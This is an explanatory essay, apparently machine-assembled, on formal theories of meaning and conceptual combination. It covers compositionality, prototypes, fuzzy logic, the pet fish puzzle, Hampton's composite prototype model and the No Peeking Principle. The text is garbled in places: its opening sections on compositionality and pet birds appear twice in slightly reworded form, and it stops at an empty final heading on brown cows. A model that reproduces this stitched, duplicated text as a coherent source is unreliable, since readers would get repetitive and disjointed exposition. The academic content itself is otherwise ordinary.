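# Why formal models of meaning struggle to include world knowledge: the No Peeking Principle, extensional feedback and Searle's ceteris paribus argument

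## What do formal models of meaning include, and what do they leave out?

A formal theory of meaning is a set of explicit rules for working out what a phrase or sentence means from the meanings of its words and the grammar that joins them. Linguists and philosophers have built such theories, modelled on logic, since about 1970. But people also understand phrases by using what they know about the things those phrases name, and that knowledge has proved hard to include in the rules.

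Most people know that pet birds live in cages, although living in a cage is not part of the meaning of "pet" or "bird". In *Emergent Attributes in Combined Concepts*, the psychologist James Hampton (1996) had separate groups of people rate how important various properties were for pets, for birds, and for "pets that are also birds". People rated living in a cage as important only for the combination. According to *Typicality and Compositionality* (Hampton and Jönsson, 2012), this property probably comes from memories of pet shops and of friends' homes where a bird is kept. Psychologists call properties that appear only in the combination emergent attributes. They were rare in Hampton's data, 3 out of 174 on his strictest scoring, but even one is a problem for a theory restricted to the two words and their grammar, because such a theory cannot produce it. To account for the cage, a theory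 would have to include what people know about birds, houses and open windows, and it is not obvious where that would stop.

### Compositionality

The restriction comes from the principle of compositionality, which holds that the meanings of an expression's parts, and the way they combine, determine the meaning of the whole. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004), most current work in semantics presupposes this principle. Nefdt and Potts (2024), in *Compositionality*, credit its modern form to the logician Richard Montague, who saw "no important theoretical difference" between natural languages and the artificial languages of logic.

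Their example is "the kitten sleeps quietly". One rule combines the meanings of "the" and "kitten", and another combines those of "sleeps" and "quietly". A last rule combines the two results into the meaning of the sentence. Each rule can use only the meanings it takes as input, so no fact about actual kittens enters at any step. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality in Language*, a compositional rule also cannot directly use the earlier conversation, the speaker's intentions or the objects in the room. These affect the sentence's meaning only through a word like "she", whose own meaning depends on them.

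The main reason to accept such a tight restriction is productivity, the ability of finite minds to understand endlessly many new phrases. You can understand the sentence "There is a cauliflower-shaped spacecraft from Saturn on television" even though nobody taught it to you and you cannot have memorised it. If English is compositional, knowing the words and being able to parse the sentence is enough.

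The other standard argument is from systematicity. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Hampton (2017), in *Compositionality and Concepts*, describes the explanation that the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore favour, which is that the mind has fixed symbols for John, Mary and loving, and slots them into sentence frames. A person who can form one of these thoughts can therefore form the other by swapping the names.

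A mind of that sort would be, at least in part, a formal symbol system, which stores discrete symbols and changes them by rules that depend only on their form. To add 7 and 5 on paper, for example, you write 2 and carry 1, whether the numerals stand for sheep or dollars. People can also draw inferences from the form of sentences alone, which Hampton and Jönsson illustrate with nonsense words. People told that if all lokies pling then all maks flug, and that all lokies do pling, may well accept that all maks flug.

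Both arguments are inferences to the best explanation, so they are weaker if there are good alternative explanations. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone who hears a new sentence also knows what came before it, who is speaking and what is in view. Any of these could help determine the sentence's meaning without making new sentences unintelligible. Hampton and Jönsson go further, arguing that a language is productive because of recursion, a rule's ability to apply again to its own output, as in "apartment dog", "apartment dog coat", "apartment dog coat cleaner". A recursive rule could still generate endless phrases if general knowledge were used at every step.

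Systematicity is also less consistent than the example of John and Mary suggests. "Mary loves ice-cream" is easier to understand than "ice-cream loves Mary", and someone can know what "natural disaster" and "wine selection" mean without knowing what "natural selection" means. Hampton and Jönsson think a theory with richer word meanings has an advantage here because it can explain which swaps will cause problems. On such a theory, the concept of love includes what sorts of things can love. That seems right to me, but it doesn't refute the core of the argument.

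## What do formal models of meaning include, and what do they leave out?

A formal theory of meaning is a set of explicit rules for working out what a phrase or sentence means from the meanings of its words and the grammar that joins them. Linguists and philosophers have built such theories, modeled on logic, since about 1970. But people also use what they know about the things a phrase names to understand it, and that knowledge has proved hard to include in the rules.

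Most people know that pet birds live in cages, although living in a cage is not part of the meaning of "pet" or "bird". In *Emergent Attributes in Combined Concepts*, the psychologist James Hampton (1996) reports that separate groups of people rated how important various properties were for pets, for birds, and for "pets that are also birds", and that living in a cage was rated important only for the combination. *Typicality and Compositionality* (Hampton and Jönsson 2012) suggests that people probably remember the cages from pet shops and the homes of friends who keep a bird. Properties that appear only in the combination, which psychologists call emergent attributes, were rare in Hampton's data (3 out of 174 on his strictest scoring). But even one is a problem for a theory restricted to the two words and their grammar, because such a theory cannot produce it. A theory that accounts for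 the cage has to include what people know about birds, houses and open windows, and it is not obvious where that would stop.

### Compositionality

The restriction comes from the principle of compositionality, which holds that the meanings of an expression's parts, and the way they combine, determine the meaning of the whole. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004), most current work in semantics presupposes this principle. Nefdt and Potts (2024), in *Compositionality*, credit its modern form to the logician Richard Montague, who saw "no important theoretical difference" between natural languages and the artificial languages of logic.

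Their example is "the kitten sleeps quietly". One rule takes the meanings of "the" and "kitten" and returns a meaning for the pair, call it α. Another takes the meanings of "sleeps" and "quietly" and returns β. A last rule takes α and β and returns the meaning of the sentence. Each rule has access only to its inputs, and no fact about actual kittens enters at any step. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality in Language*, the meaning of a sentence also cannot depend directly on the earlier conversation, the speaker's intentions or the objects in the room. These can affect it only through a word like "she", whose own meaning depends on them.

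People accept such a tight restriction mainly because of productivity, the ability of finite minds to understand endlessly many new phrases. You understood the sentence "There is a cauliflower-shaped spacecraft from Saturn on television" even though nobody ever taught it to you. If English is compositional, knowing the words and being able to parse the sentence were enough.

The other standard argument is from systematicity. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Hampton (2017), in *Compositionality and Concepts*, describes the explanation that the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore favour. In their view, the mind has fixed symbols for John, Mary and loving, and puts them into sentence frames. Swapping the names then produces the second thought without any new symbols.

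A mind of that sort would be, at least in part, a formal symbol system, which stores discrete symbols and changes them by rules that depend only on their form. When you add 7 and 5 on paper, for example, you write 2 and carry 1 whether the numerals stand for sheep or dollars. People can also reason with words by form alone. In Hampton and Jönsson's nonsense example, people who are told that if all lokies pling then all maks flug, and that all lokies do pling, may well accept that all maks flug.

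Productivity and systematicity both support compositionality as the best explanation of what people can do, so that support weakens if another explanation works as well. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a hearer faced with a new sentence also knows what came before it, who is speaking and what is in view. Any of these could help determine the sentence's meaning, and people could still understand new sentences. Hampton and Jönsson add that a language is productive because of recursion, a rule's ability to apply again to its own output, as in "apartment dog", "apartment dog coat" and so on. A recursive rule could still generate endless phrases if interpreting them required general knowledge at every step.

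Systematicity is also less consistent than the John and Mary example suggests. "Ice-cream loves Mary" is harder to understand than "Mary loves ice-cream", and someone can know what "natural disaster" and "wine selection" mean without knowing what "natural selection" means. Hampton and Jönsson think a theory with richer word meanings can better explain which swaps will fail, because its concept of love includes what sorts of things can love. The two arguments therefore make a good case that understanding relies on reusable parts and general rules, but they do not establish that the rules must ignore everything else.

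Defenders of compositionality can also point to its record of handling apparent counterexamples. "Every girl loves some sport" is a single string of words with two meanings: each girl loves at least one sport, or there is one sport they all love. The most common solution gives the sentence two grammatical structures, one for each meaning. Over several decades, linguists have dealt with many apparent counterexamples in similar ways, but some remain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists generic statements as a kind that may never get a compositional analysis. These are general claims that tolerate exceptions, such as "Pet birds live in cages".

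### What words contribute

So far "the meaning of a word" has stood for whatever the rules take as input. There are two main candidates. The extension of a word is the set of things it applies to, so that the extension of "fish" includes every cod, trout and guppy. Its intension, as psychologists use the term, is the properties that characterise those things, such as having gills and living in water. (Formal semanticists use "intension" for something else, a function that gives the word's extension in each possible situation.)

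In some cases the intension settles the extension exactly. Hampton (2024), in *Varieties of Natural Concepts*, recalls serving on a London jury and hearing the judge explain the crime of receiving stolen goods. The accused must have had the property, someone must have stolen it beforehand, and the accused must have known that. Anyone who meets all the conditions is guilty and nobody else is. Few everyday words work like this. Cooks count squid and lobster as fish, and encyclopedias describe fish as cold-blooded but make an exception for tuna. When people list the properties of a category, they include some that are true of all its members and others that are true of hardly any. Hampton's examples in *Thinking Intuitively* are that birds have feathers, cats have tails and dogs bite postal workers.

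Many psychologists therefore think that people store a prototype for a word like "bird", a mental summary of the properties that members typically have, each with a weight. The prototype would include flying, having a beak and hatching from an egg. A penguin can't fly, so it is a less typical bird, but it is still a bird. Typicality is how good an example of a category something is, and it can vary even among clear members, as robins are more typical birds than ostriches. Membership can also be unclear. For example, it is unclear whether a carpet is furniture.

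When words are sharply defined, it makes no difference whether a theory works with extensions or intensions. *Concepts and Cognitive Science* (Laurence and Margolis, 1999) describes the classical theory of concepts, on which a concept consists of conditions that are each necessary and jointly sufficient. Suppose "bachelor" stands for the features male, adult, unmarried and human, and "doctor" for having a medical qualification and practising medicine. The extensional way to get "bachelor doctor" is to take the set of bachelors, B, and the set of doctors, D, and keep whoever is in both, B ∩ D. The intensional way is to pool the features and look for people who have all six. Someone has all six exactly when he is both a bachelor and a doctor, so the two methods always pick out the same people.

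Hampton and Jönsson, who gave this example, note that the result holds when at most one of the words is vague, as in "bald bachelor". The methods can give different results when both words are vague or when prototypes replace definitions. This led to the pet fish puzzle, in which something can be a good example of a pet fish but a poor example of both a pet and a fish.

A formal model can also get the reference of a phrase right and still leave out something nearly everyone knows about the things it refers to. Suppose "pet" and "bird" had definitions as crisp as those of "bachelor" and "doctor". Intersecting the two sets would pick out the right animals, including parrots and budgerigars, and combining the features would describe feathered creatures that somebody keeps for company. Neither operation would include the fact that pet birds are typically kept in cages.

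More sophisticated rules of combination would not help, as an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. Green things are common and so are fish, but green fish are fairly rare. In a world with just as many green things and just as many fish, but where far more of the fish were green, the normal features of green things and of fish could stay the same, yet green fish would no longer be rare. Since a function must return the same output for the same inputs, no function can derive the normal features of green fish from those of green things and fish alone, and someone has to observe the fish to learn them.

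### The dictionary and the encyclopedia

Theorists usually describe what is missing by distinguishing a dictionary from an encyclopedia. The dictionary holds what a speaker must know to know the word, for instance that a pet is an animal someone keeps for company. The encyclopedia holds everything else the speaker believes about pets, including the price of birdseed. Formal theories of meaning include the dictionary and leave the encyclopedia to psychology or to the study of how people use sentences in conversation.

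Nefdt and Potts illustrate this division of labour with "I saw a crane pick up a steel beam". The rules of meaning produce two acceptable readings, one with a bird and one with a machine, and the hearer then uses knowledge of birds and beams to choose the machine. Using knowledge only to choose between finished readings is reasonable for "crane", but it fits the cage less well, since "pet bird" does not have separate caged and uncaged readings. Knowledge adds the cage to its only reading.

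Psychologists and philosophers of mind make a related distinction. In *Concepts*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the philosopher Nicholas Shea distinguishes a concept, the mental representation that refers to a thing, from a conception, the information a person uses to recognise the thing and reason about it. Someone's conception of Paris may include the fact that the Eiffel Tower is there. Two people can have very different conceptions of Paris and still be thinking about the same city.

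It is less clear that there is a real line between dictionary and encyclopedia. Hampton considers a person who can identify snakes perfectly well but believes they are slimy. On one view this person has the wrong concept of a snake, while on another the concept is fine, because it picks out the right animals, and the person just has a false belief about them. It is hard to think of anything the person might do with a snake that would settle whether the mistake is in the dictionary entry or the encyclopedia entry.

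The American philosopher W. V. Quine gave the general form of this doubt in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951). He asked what distinguishes a sentence that is supposedly true by meaning alone, such as "bachelors are unmarried", from a claim about the world, such as "bachelors are untidy". Calling "bachelor" and "unmarried man" synonyms doesn't answer the question, because the accounts of synonymy he examined all relied on the idea of truth by meaning, which they were supposed to explain. He also held that experience tests our beliefs together rather than one at a time, so under enough pressure people could give up any of them, including those that looked like definitions. Astronomers did something similar in 2006, when they voted to redefine "planet" in a way that excluded Pluto.

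If Quine is right, a semanticist may still keep a short dictionary for convenience, but can no longer claim that the nature of meaning required leaving the cage out.

### Three separate questions

People who argue about pet birds and their cages tend to treat three questions as one: whether a theory of meaning should use world knowledge, whether symbols can represent that knowledge, and whether a system that represents it understands anything.

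Whether a theory should use world knowledge depends on what the theory is for. Hampton (1996), in *Conceptual combination*, says that nobody can expect a theory of how concepts combine to predict facts that people learn from acquaintance with pet birds, or fault it for failing to. The psychologist Lance Rips had already named this restriction the No Peeking Principle. Yet Hampton and Jönsson would amend the principle of compositionality for concepts to include general knowledge as well as the parts and how they are combined. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the first concerns what a rule of combination can fairly be expected to predict, while the second concerns everything that goes into the concept a person ends up with.

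Whether knowledge can be represented in symbols is a separate question from whether it belongs in a word's meaning. Hampton describes the view, which he takes from Fodor, that someone who knows the sea is rough in a storm has a sentence-like structure in the mind, with symbols for the sea, roughness and storms. He allows that some knowledge is not like this, such as how to serve at tennis or recognise a face. A theorist could accept all of this and still exclude storms from the meaning of "sea". The philosopher John Searle claims that understanding rests on a Background of capacities, which nobody can fully write down. His claim concerns whether knowledge can be represented, so it would be a serious problem even for a theory without the No Peeking Principle.

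A pet shop's stock database might contain the line "pet birds: cage", which a program retrieves whenever a customer types "pet bird". The shop has put a piece of world knowledge into symbols, but hardly anyone would conclude that the database understands what a pet bird is. Shea similarly cautions in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science that, although the way large language models represent words may sometimes reflect structure in the world, it does not follow that they understand what they represent. Conversely, if some of what people know about birds could not be put into symbols, a symbol system would lack that knowledge, but it would take a further argument to show that the system understood nothing at all.

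## Can the meaning of "pet fish" be computed from "pet" and "fish" alone?

It is less obvious how to combine "pet" and "fish" than "bachelor" and "doctor", because "pet" and "fish" have better and worse examples rather than sharp definitions. A guppy is a better example of a pet than a shark is, but a worse one than a spaniel. A theory needs a way to use judgements like these to predict how good an example of a pet fish a guppy is. Psychologists have proposed several rules for doing this, which differ mainly in how much of each concept they can use.

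### Combining degrees

The simplest proposal uses one number for each concept. It comes from fuzzy logic, which the engineer Lotfi Zadeh introduced in 1965. In ordinary logic a statement is either true or false. In fuzzy logic it can have any value from 0 (false) to 1 (true), so "John is tall" might have the value 0.8. If a is the degree to which something is a pet and b the degree to which it is a fish, Zadeh's basic rule for "and" takes the smaller of the two:

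degree of "pet fish" = min(a, b)

Someone who is tall to degree 0.8 and handsome to degree 0.6 is therefore tall and handsome to degree 0.6. Zadeh also offered a rule that multiplies the two values, which here gives 0.48. Hampton points out in *The combination of prototype concepts* that both rules agree with ordinary logic when the only values are 0 and 1. The rules also had some early success with unrelated statements. In 1977 the psychologist Gregg Oden could predict how true people would find "A penguin is a bird and a tomato is a fruit" from how true they found each half.

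Related concepts are harder, as the pet fish puzzle shows. The psychologists Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith, who raised it in 1981, argued that a guppy is not a very typical pet, since people can't stroke it, and not a very typical fish, since people don't eat it, but that it is an excellent example of a pet fish. Smith and Osherson (1982), in *Conceptual Combination And Fuzzy Set Theory*, suggest values of 0.7 for the guppy as a pet and 0.3 as a fish. The minimum rule then makes it a pet fish to degree 0.3, and multiplying gives 0.21. Different values would not help, because neither rule can give a result above the smaller of the two. An apple with stripes raises the same problem, because it is a better example of a striped apple than of an apple or a striped thing. Psychologists call this pattern the guppy effect.

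Osherson and Smith had relied on their own intuitions, so they then tested the claim with pictures of 48 objects. One group of 20 people rated how well each object exemplified an adjective such as "brown", another group rated the objects against a noun such as "apple", and a third rated them against the whole phrase. Some adjectives described objects that were poor examples of the noun, as "brown" does with apples. Objects that fitted those phrases averaged 6.93 for the adjective, 3.54 for the noun and 8.52 for the phrase on a ten-point scale. The minimum rule predicts 3.54 for the phrase, which is too low by about half the scale. The rule also failed for phrases like "unsliced apple" (8.71, 7.25 and 8.65), where Smith and Osherson had expected it to work. Multiplying or averaging the two ratings did no better. Taking the larger rating worked for phrases like "unsliced apple" but not for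 those like "brown apple", and fuzzy logic already needs that rule for "or".

Hampton and Jönsson report that the guppy did not show the guppy effect when researchers tested it, although plenty of other things do. The effect also seems to be uncommon in phrases such as "machines which are also vehicles". Chater, Lyon and Myers (1990), in *Why Are Conjunctive Categories Overextended?*, found it in only 3% of their ratings. But even rare cases count against the minimum rule, which allows none, and with brown apples the discrepancy was large.

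Osherson and Smith (1982), in *Gradedness and conceptual combination*, ruled out every formula that computes the value for a combination from the values for its parts alone. Their example is a shape halfway between a circle and a square. It is as good a circle as it is a square, so it has the same value, s, for both. If r is the degree to which it is round, any function f gives the same value, f(r, s), for "round square" and "round circle", yet the shape is a much better round square than a round circle.

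This argument assumes that "round" supplies the same number in both phrases. A defender of fuzzy logic could deny that, because the meaning of many adjectives depends on the noun. Hampton observes in *Conceptual Combinations and Fuzzy Logic* that a large ant is much smaller than a small cat. The shape might similarly be round for a square without being round for a circle. But working out how round something is for a square requires information about what squares are like, which a degree of membership doesn't contain.

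This doesn't refute compositionality, because a theory can still compute the meaning of "pet fish" from the meanings of "pet" and "fish", as long as those meanings include some of what people think pets and fish are like.

### Changing one property

Smith, Osherson, Rips et al. (1988), in *Combining Prototypes*, built a theory of this richer sort for adjectives and nouns, called the selective modification model. In this model, a prototype is a list of attributes, which for apples include colour, shape and texture. Each attribute has a weight, which reflects how useful it is for telling apples from other things, and a number of votes divided among its possible values. Hampton illustrates this with 25 votes for the colour of apples: red 10, green 8, yellow 5 and brown 2. Red gets the most votes because the model comes from the United States, where red apples are the most common.

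The adjective "brown" changes this prototype by moving all 25 votes to brown and raising the weight of colour. Shape and texture stay as they were.

The model then works out how typical an object is by comparing its votes with those of the prototype, one attribute at a time. In its simplest form the calculation is:

score = weight × (shared votes − votes only the prototype has − votes only the object has)

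In Smith and colleagues' illustration, colour has a weight of 1 and an adjective doubles it. An actual brown apple has 25 votes for brown. It shares 2 of them with the prototype of an apple, which leaves 23 unmatched votes on each side, so its colour score is 2 − 23 − 23 = −44. All 25 votes match the prototype of a brown apple, so the score with the doubled weight is 2 × 25 = 50. The same calculations for a red apple give the other row.

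| Colour score of | as an "apple" | as a "brown apple" | as a "red apple" |
|---|---|---|---|
| an actual brown apple | −44 | 50 | −100 |
| an actual red apple | −20 | −100 | 50 |

These scores match people's ratings. People rate a brown apple as more typical of "brown apple" than of "apple", and a red apple as less typical of "brown apple" than of "apple". The adjective makes more difference to the brown apple's score (94 points) than to the red one's (70) because "brown" has more votes to move. It also makes more difference to the brown apple in people's ratings. The scores imply that a brown apple should suit "brown apple" about as well as a red apple suits "red apple", and in the picture experiment the averages for those two kinds of phrase were 8.52 and 8.87.

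Hampton notes that moving the votes would be enough to explain why a brown apple fits "brown apple" better than "apple". The extra weight is needed because, without it, a perfectly formed brown apple could count as a better "red apple" than a small, oddly shaped red one.

To test the model properly, Smith and colleagues took the votes from people instead of inventing them. Sixty students listed properties of fruits or vegetables, and each property got as many votes as it had mentions. Another 30 students rated how typical the same items were of phrases such as "red fruit" and "long vegetable". For the four vegetable phrases, the correlation between predictions and ratings averaged 0.88. The researchers tuned four parameters to fit the ratings, but the votes came from a different task, so this is good evidence that people combine concepts in something like the way the model describes. The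 model did badly on "white fruit" and "long fruit". Smith and colleagues blamed their choice of items, since hardly any of the fruits were white or long, and the model did better in later studies that used only "red" and "round".

But some adjectives do much more than set one value. A fake apple may have the colour and shape of an apple, but it has a different origin and taste, and it isn't an apple. Even "wooden" seems to affect size as well as material. Medin and Shoben (1988), in *Context and Structure in Conceptual Combination*, found that people consider small spoons more typical than large ones, but that the order reverses for wooden spoons. Smith and colleagues reply that people may be remembering wooden spoons they have come across. That would protect their rule for adjectives, but it would also mean that the rule alone can't explain how people rate familiar phrases.

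The half-way shape is a problem for this model too. Smith and colleagues discuss a version of the problem in which an object midway between a block and a ball seems a better round block than a round ball. In the model, "round" moves every shape vote to round for both nouns, so the object gets the same score for both phrases unless blocks and balls start with different numbers of shape votes, which they find very doubtful. They suggest leaving a few of the block's votes on "square". The most typical round block would then be slightly less than perfectly round, a prediction they had not yet tested.

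The model also cannot determine what belongs in a category. A strawberry gets the same 50 points for colour as a red apple, and it shares several other properties with apples because it is a fruit. A high enough threshold would keep strawberries out of the category of red apples, but it could also exclude a small, misshapen red apple. Lowering the weight of colour would bring back the problem of the well-formed brown apple. Hampton concludes that the model is very unlikely to separate red apples from all other fruits. He says that Smith and colleagues limited it to typicality and left membership to a core of defining features.

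### Pooling the properties

Hampton wanted one model for both typicality and membership. In his composite prototype model of 1987, people who hear "sports which are also games" combine the prototypes of sports and games into a single new prototype. An activity belongs to the combined category if it is similar enough to that prototype, and the more similar it is, the more typical it is. (In the full model, people also drop some properties and add others, partly by drawing on general knowledge.)

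Hampton explains the basic mechanism with two imaginary concepts, each with three features. An item belongs to a concept if it has at least two of that concept's features. The conjunction's prototype has all six features, and an item belongs to the conjunction if it has at least four of them, because the threshold for each concept was two out of three.

Suppose sports typically involve exertion, special clothing and championships, while games typically involve rules, an opponent and fun. An activity counts as a sport or a game if it has at least two of the three features on that list, and as a sport which is also a game if it has at least four of the six features combined. Chess has all three features of games but only one feature of sports, championships. It therefore counts as a sport which is also a game, even though it doesn't count as a sport.

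Accepting something in the combination but not in one of its parts is called overextension. The opposite error can't happen in this toy case, because anything with at least two features from each list has at least four altogether. If the threshold were five out of six, chess would no longer qualify, and neither would some activities that are both sports and games. Hampton acknowledges that the balance between the two errors depends on the threshold, and says that people seem to set it quite low. He infers the threshold from their answers, so the model is better at explaining how overextension could arise than at predicting how much there will be.

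The same trade-off appears with qualities that vary continuously. Hampton and Jönsson imagine two apples that are equally close to being ripe. Both are clearly red, but one is redder. If people judge "red ripe apple" by overall similarity, the redder apple is more likely to qualify because its extra redness makes up for its lack of ripeness.

### Sports which are also games

In an experiment published in 1988, Hampton gave 36 people a list of 43 activities and asked which were sports and which were games. Four weeks later, the same people decided which of the activities were "sports which are games" or "games which are sports". They accepted 25% of the games they had said were not sports and 54% of the sports they had said were not games, and they rejected 11% of the activities they had put in both categories. If the phrases stood for the overlap of two sets, people would have accepted every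 activity they had put in both categories and no others.

People forget things and change their minds in four weeks, so some inconsistency would be normal. Chater and colleagues reasoned that if people apply the logical rule on both occasions and are merely unsure about particular activities, then on average as many activities should move into the combined category as out of it. They also suspected that Hampton's answer scale favoured his own theory. It ran from −3 to +3 and combined membership with typicality, so nobody could rate a non-member as more typical than a member. They repeated a later version of his study with six other pairs of categories, first using his scale. Overextensions made up 15.6% of all responses and the opposite error only 2.9%, far from an even balance. In a second, better-designed experiment, they asked about membership alone. People still overextended, which removes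 the most serious doubt about Hampton's result.

Chater and colleagues propose instead that people become more lenient as a phrase sets more conditions, because in real life they often have to settle for the best overall fit. In Hampton's example, someone who wants a home within an hour of work and with at least 80 square metres of floor space might accept 70 square metres if the home is only 30 minutes away. On this explanation, people could understand the phrase just as a logician would and apply it leniently, without merging "sport" and "game" into anything new.

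Chater and colleagues found more overextension with three categories than with two, as they had predicted. But pooling features could have the same effect. If three concepts have three features each and an item needs six of the nine to qualify, it could qualify with all the features of two concepts and none of the third's. So the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

Other combinations give odder results. In one of Hampton's studies, nobody in one group called a mushroom a fruit and half of a second group called it a vegetable, but 90% of a third group called it "either a fruit or a vegetable". In another study, 74% of one group called a tree house a dwelling and 20% of a second group said it was not a building, but everyone in a third group agreed that it was "a dwelling that is not a building".

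Across several experiments, Hampton could explain about 94% of the variation in how strongly items belonged to a conjunction from how strongly they belonged to its two parts. The best-fitting formula was close to an average, so a high value for one part could make up for a low value for the other. This partly revives fuzzy logic, since the only inputs are degrees of membership. Some researchers have since tried to fit such data with the mathematics of quantum theory. But the formula has to change with the concepts. People exclude things from "hobbies or games" that they accept as hobbies, but they include extra things in "fruits or vegetables". It is much easier to fit a formula to each pair after seeing the answers than to find one rule that works for any two words.

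### Does logic still decide what belongs?

Osherson and Smith argue that similarity to a prototype should play no part in deciding membership in a category. On their view, a prototype explains why some pet fish are better examples than others, but a creature is a pet fish only if it is both a pet and a fish. Each word's meaning has a core that determines membership, and "and" combines these cores as it does in logic. If membership depended on similarity, they argue, it could be true that chess is a sport which is also a game but false that chess is a sport, which is absurd. They add that ostriches are atypical but fully birds, so typicality and membership can't be the same thing.

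Hampton agrees that typicality and membership are not the same, but thinks that both depend on similarity. As something becomes more similar to the prototype of a bird, its typicality keeps rising. Its membership stays at 0 until similarity reaches a certain level, then climbs to 1 and stays there. Ostriches and robins are both similar enough to have a membership of 1, so an ostrich can be a less typical bird than a robin and still be fully a bird. This answers the argument based on ostriches, but it doesn't show that membership depends on similarity.

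An experiment with coloured letters bears more directly on that. Hampton used a figure half way between an A and an H, which people were equally likely to call either. One copy was a bright, typical red and another was a pale red with a hint of purple. Everyone agreed that both were red, so if people judged colour and shape separately, they should have accepted the two equally often as a "red H". Hampton found that typicality still mattered when membership was not in doubt, with a clear red making up for a doubtful shape. A similar experiment with cartoon faces had mixed results. Hampton reports that being a more typical child could make up for a borderline happy expression, but a more typical expression did not make up for a borderline age.

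A defender of logic can still say that these experiments show how people apply phrases, not what the phrases mean, just as people's mistakes in arithmetic don't change the rules of addition. Hampton disagrees, because he thinks the main evidence about what words mean has to be ordinary speakers' sense of what they mean. His participants also didn't always treat their answers as mistakes. In one study, they classed certain objects as school furniture but not as furniture, while agreeing that school furniture is a type of furniture. When Hampton then asked them to choose between "All school furniture is also furniture" and "Some school furniture is not furniture", many chose the second.

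But speakers also sense that something is wrong with saying that chess is a "sport which is also a game" but not a sport. Hampton and Jönsson suggest that people can combine prototypes in two ways. They can keep the prototypes of "sport" and "game" separate and require an item to satisfy both, which respects logic. Or they can merge them into one, which leads to overextension. This seems the most reasonable reading of the evidence, since it accounts for both the answers people give and their discomfort when someone points out the inconsistency, but it doesn't predict when people will use each method.

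Keeping the prototypes separate comes closest to computing "pet fish" from "pet" and "fish" alone. It identifies the right animals but leaves out what makes some of them such good examples. Merging the prototypes can supply that, but pets are typically warm and cuddly while fish are cold and slimy, and listing each word's properties doesn't settle which ones a pet fish should keep. In *Rules for Conceptual Combination*, the philosopher Paul Thagard describes "pure" rules that make such choices using only what is already in the two concepts. His theory also has two other kinds of rule.

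## What does the No Peeking Principle forbid, and why?

Thagard's pure rules follow a restriction that Lance Rips named the No Peeking Principle. The principle forbids a theory of how people combine concepts from using knowledge of the things the combined phrase refers to. For example, a theorist explaining "pet fish" can use anything in the concepts "pet" and "fish", but not facts learned by observing pet fish.

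The name comes from Rips's *The current status of research on concept combination* (1995), and other researchers have used it in two ways. Hampton uses it for a ban on, for example, describing pet birds from familiarity with actual pet birds. Gabora and Aerts's *Contextualizing Concepts using a Mathematical Generalization of the Quantum Formalism* (2002) seems to use it for Hampton's view that nobody can expect a model of combination to account for facts learned this way. The two are related, because it would be unfair to blame theorists for not predicting something from information they aren't allowed to use. But they need separate arguments, and the arguments for the ban are better.

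### What counts as peeking

According to Hampton, people who describe pet birds use the words "pet" and "bird" to pick out a class of creatures, remember some familiar members of it, and then describe those. That is peeking, and it is how people know that pet birds live in cages and sometimes talk. The principle forbids only the use of knowledge about the combination itself, so a theorist can take the contents of "pet" and "bird" as given, even if someone learned what pets are like by living with a dog. The theorist can then infer that a pet bird has feathers because birds do, or that it lives in a home because pets do.

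The psychologist Gregory Murphy collected other facts of this kind. For instance, casual shirts go on over the head, although neither shirts nor casual things in general do. Hampton adds that boiled eggs are hard while boiled potatoes are soft, and that stop signs are hexagonal. Stop signs actually have eight sides, and you have to look at one to find the mistake, because thinking about "stop" and "sign" wouldn't reveal it.

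The thing a reader peeks at doesn't have to exist. In a 1992 study by Murphy and Richard Gerrig, people read about an old woman who carves figures out of stale olives. A tiny trumpet appears in her latest one, and a character asks, "Would you like a trumpet olive?" In a different story, the same phrase could mean an olive set aside for the trumpet players' snack. Hampton says the story provides everything needed to identify the olive, so the phrase only has to point to it. A reader who knows that this trumpet olive is stale learned this from the olive in the story, which is also a kind of peeking.

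A harder case is Hampton's "beach bicycle", a bicycle for riding on the beach. People typically realise that the wheels would sink into the sand, so they suppose it has wide tyres. Wide tyres aren't part of "beach" or "bicycle", and many of these people have never ridden on a beach, so they have no beach bicycle to remember. They infer the tyres from their general knowledge of sand and wheels.

Using knowledge about sinking in sand isn't peeking if the ban covers only knowledge of the things that the phrase refers to, and Hampton thinks it is fair to expect models of combination to handle such knowledge. But using it does break the principle of compositionality, because it comes from neither the two concepts nor the grammar that joins them. On this reading, the No Peeking Principle is the weaker of the two restrictions, since a theory could obey it and still use a great deal of world knowledge.

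It can also be hard to tell whether someone has peeked to get an answer. Most people probably remember that boiled eggs are hard, which counts as peeking, but a cook who knew what heat does to egg white could work out the same answer without ever having seen a boiled egg.

### The case for the ban

Suppose a theory stated that people think pet birds have whatever properties they have noticed in pet birds. The theory would perfectly fit people's beliefs that pet birds live in cages and talk, but it would fit equally well if people said that pet birds sleep in drawers. The meanings of "pet" and "bird" matter to this theory only because they pick out the right creatures, so it can't explain how people combine those meanings.

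A theory of peeking could make predictions if it specified which birds a person had met and which ones come to mind. It might predict, for example, that someone whose only experience of birds is a parrot flying loose around a living room won't mention cages. But this would be a prediction about memory, and it wouldn't cover cases where the person has nothing relevant to remember.

That situation is common, because people constantly understand phrases for things they have never come across. Rips's example is "upside-down daisy". Medin and Rips, in *Concepts and Categories*, give the example "trout flashlight". On a fishing trip, this would presumably mean a flashlight for catching trout, not one with a picture of a trout on it.

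Some psychologists hold that a concept is a set of remembered examples. On this exemplar view, the concept of a pet bird consists of memories of particular pet birds, so peeking is built into the theory. Hampton thinks only this view explains why people associate pet birds with cages, but he adds that it explains little or nothing about how people construct unfamiliar combinations of concepts.

Murphy had used facts like the one about casual shirts to argue that combining concepts can draw on almost anything a person knows, which would make the process very hard to compute. According to Hampton, Rips replied that a phrase such as "boiled eggs" involves hardly any combining. People already have a concept of boiled eggs, as they do of scrambled, poached and fried ones, and they retrieve what they know about it. The same applies to phrases whose meaning people have to learn separately, such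 as Rips's example "bull ring", which sounds as if it should mean the ring in a bull's nose.

This is a good reply to Murphy's familiar examples. People peek after they have identified the class, so a list of the facts they find by peeking doesn't show that identifying the class was impossible to compute. But the reply doesn't help with the beach bicycle, where people have no stored concept to retrieve and still use what they know about the world.

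### Brown cows

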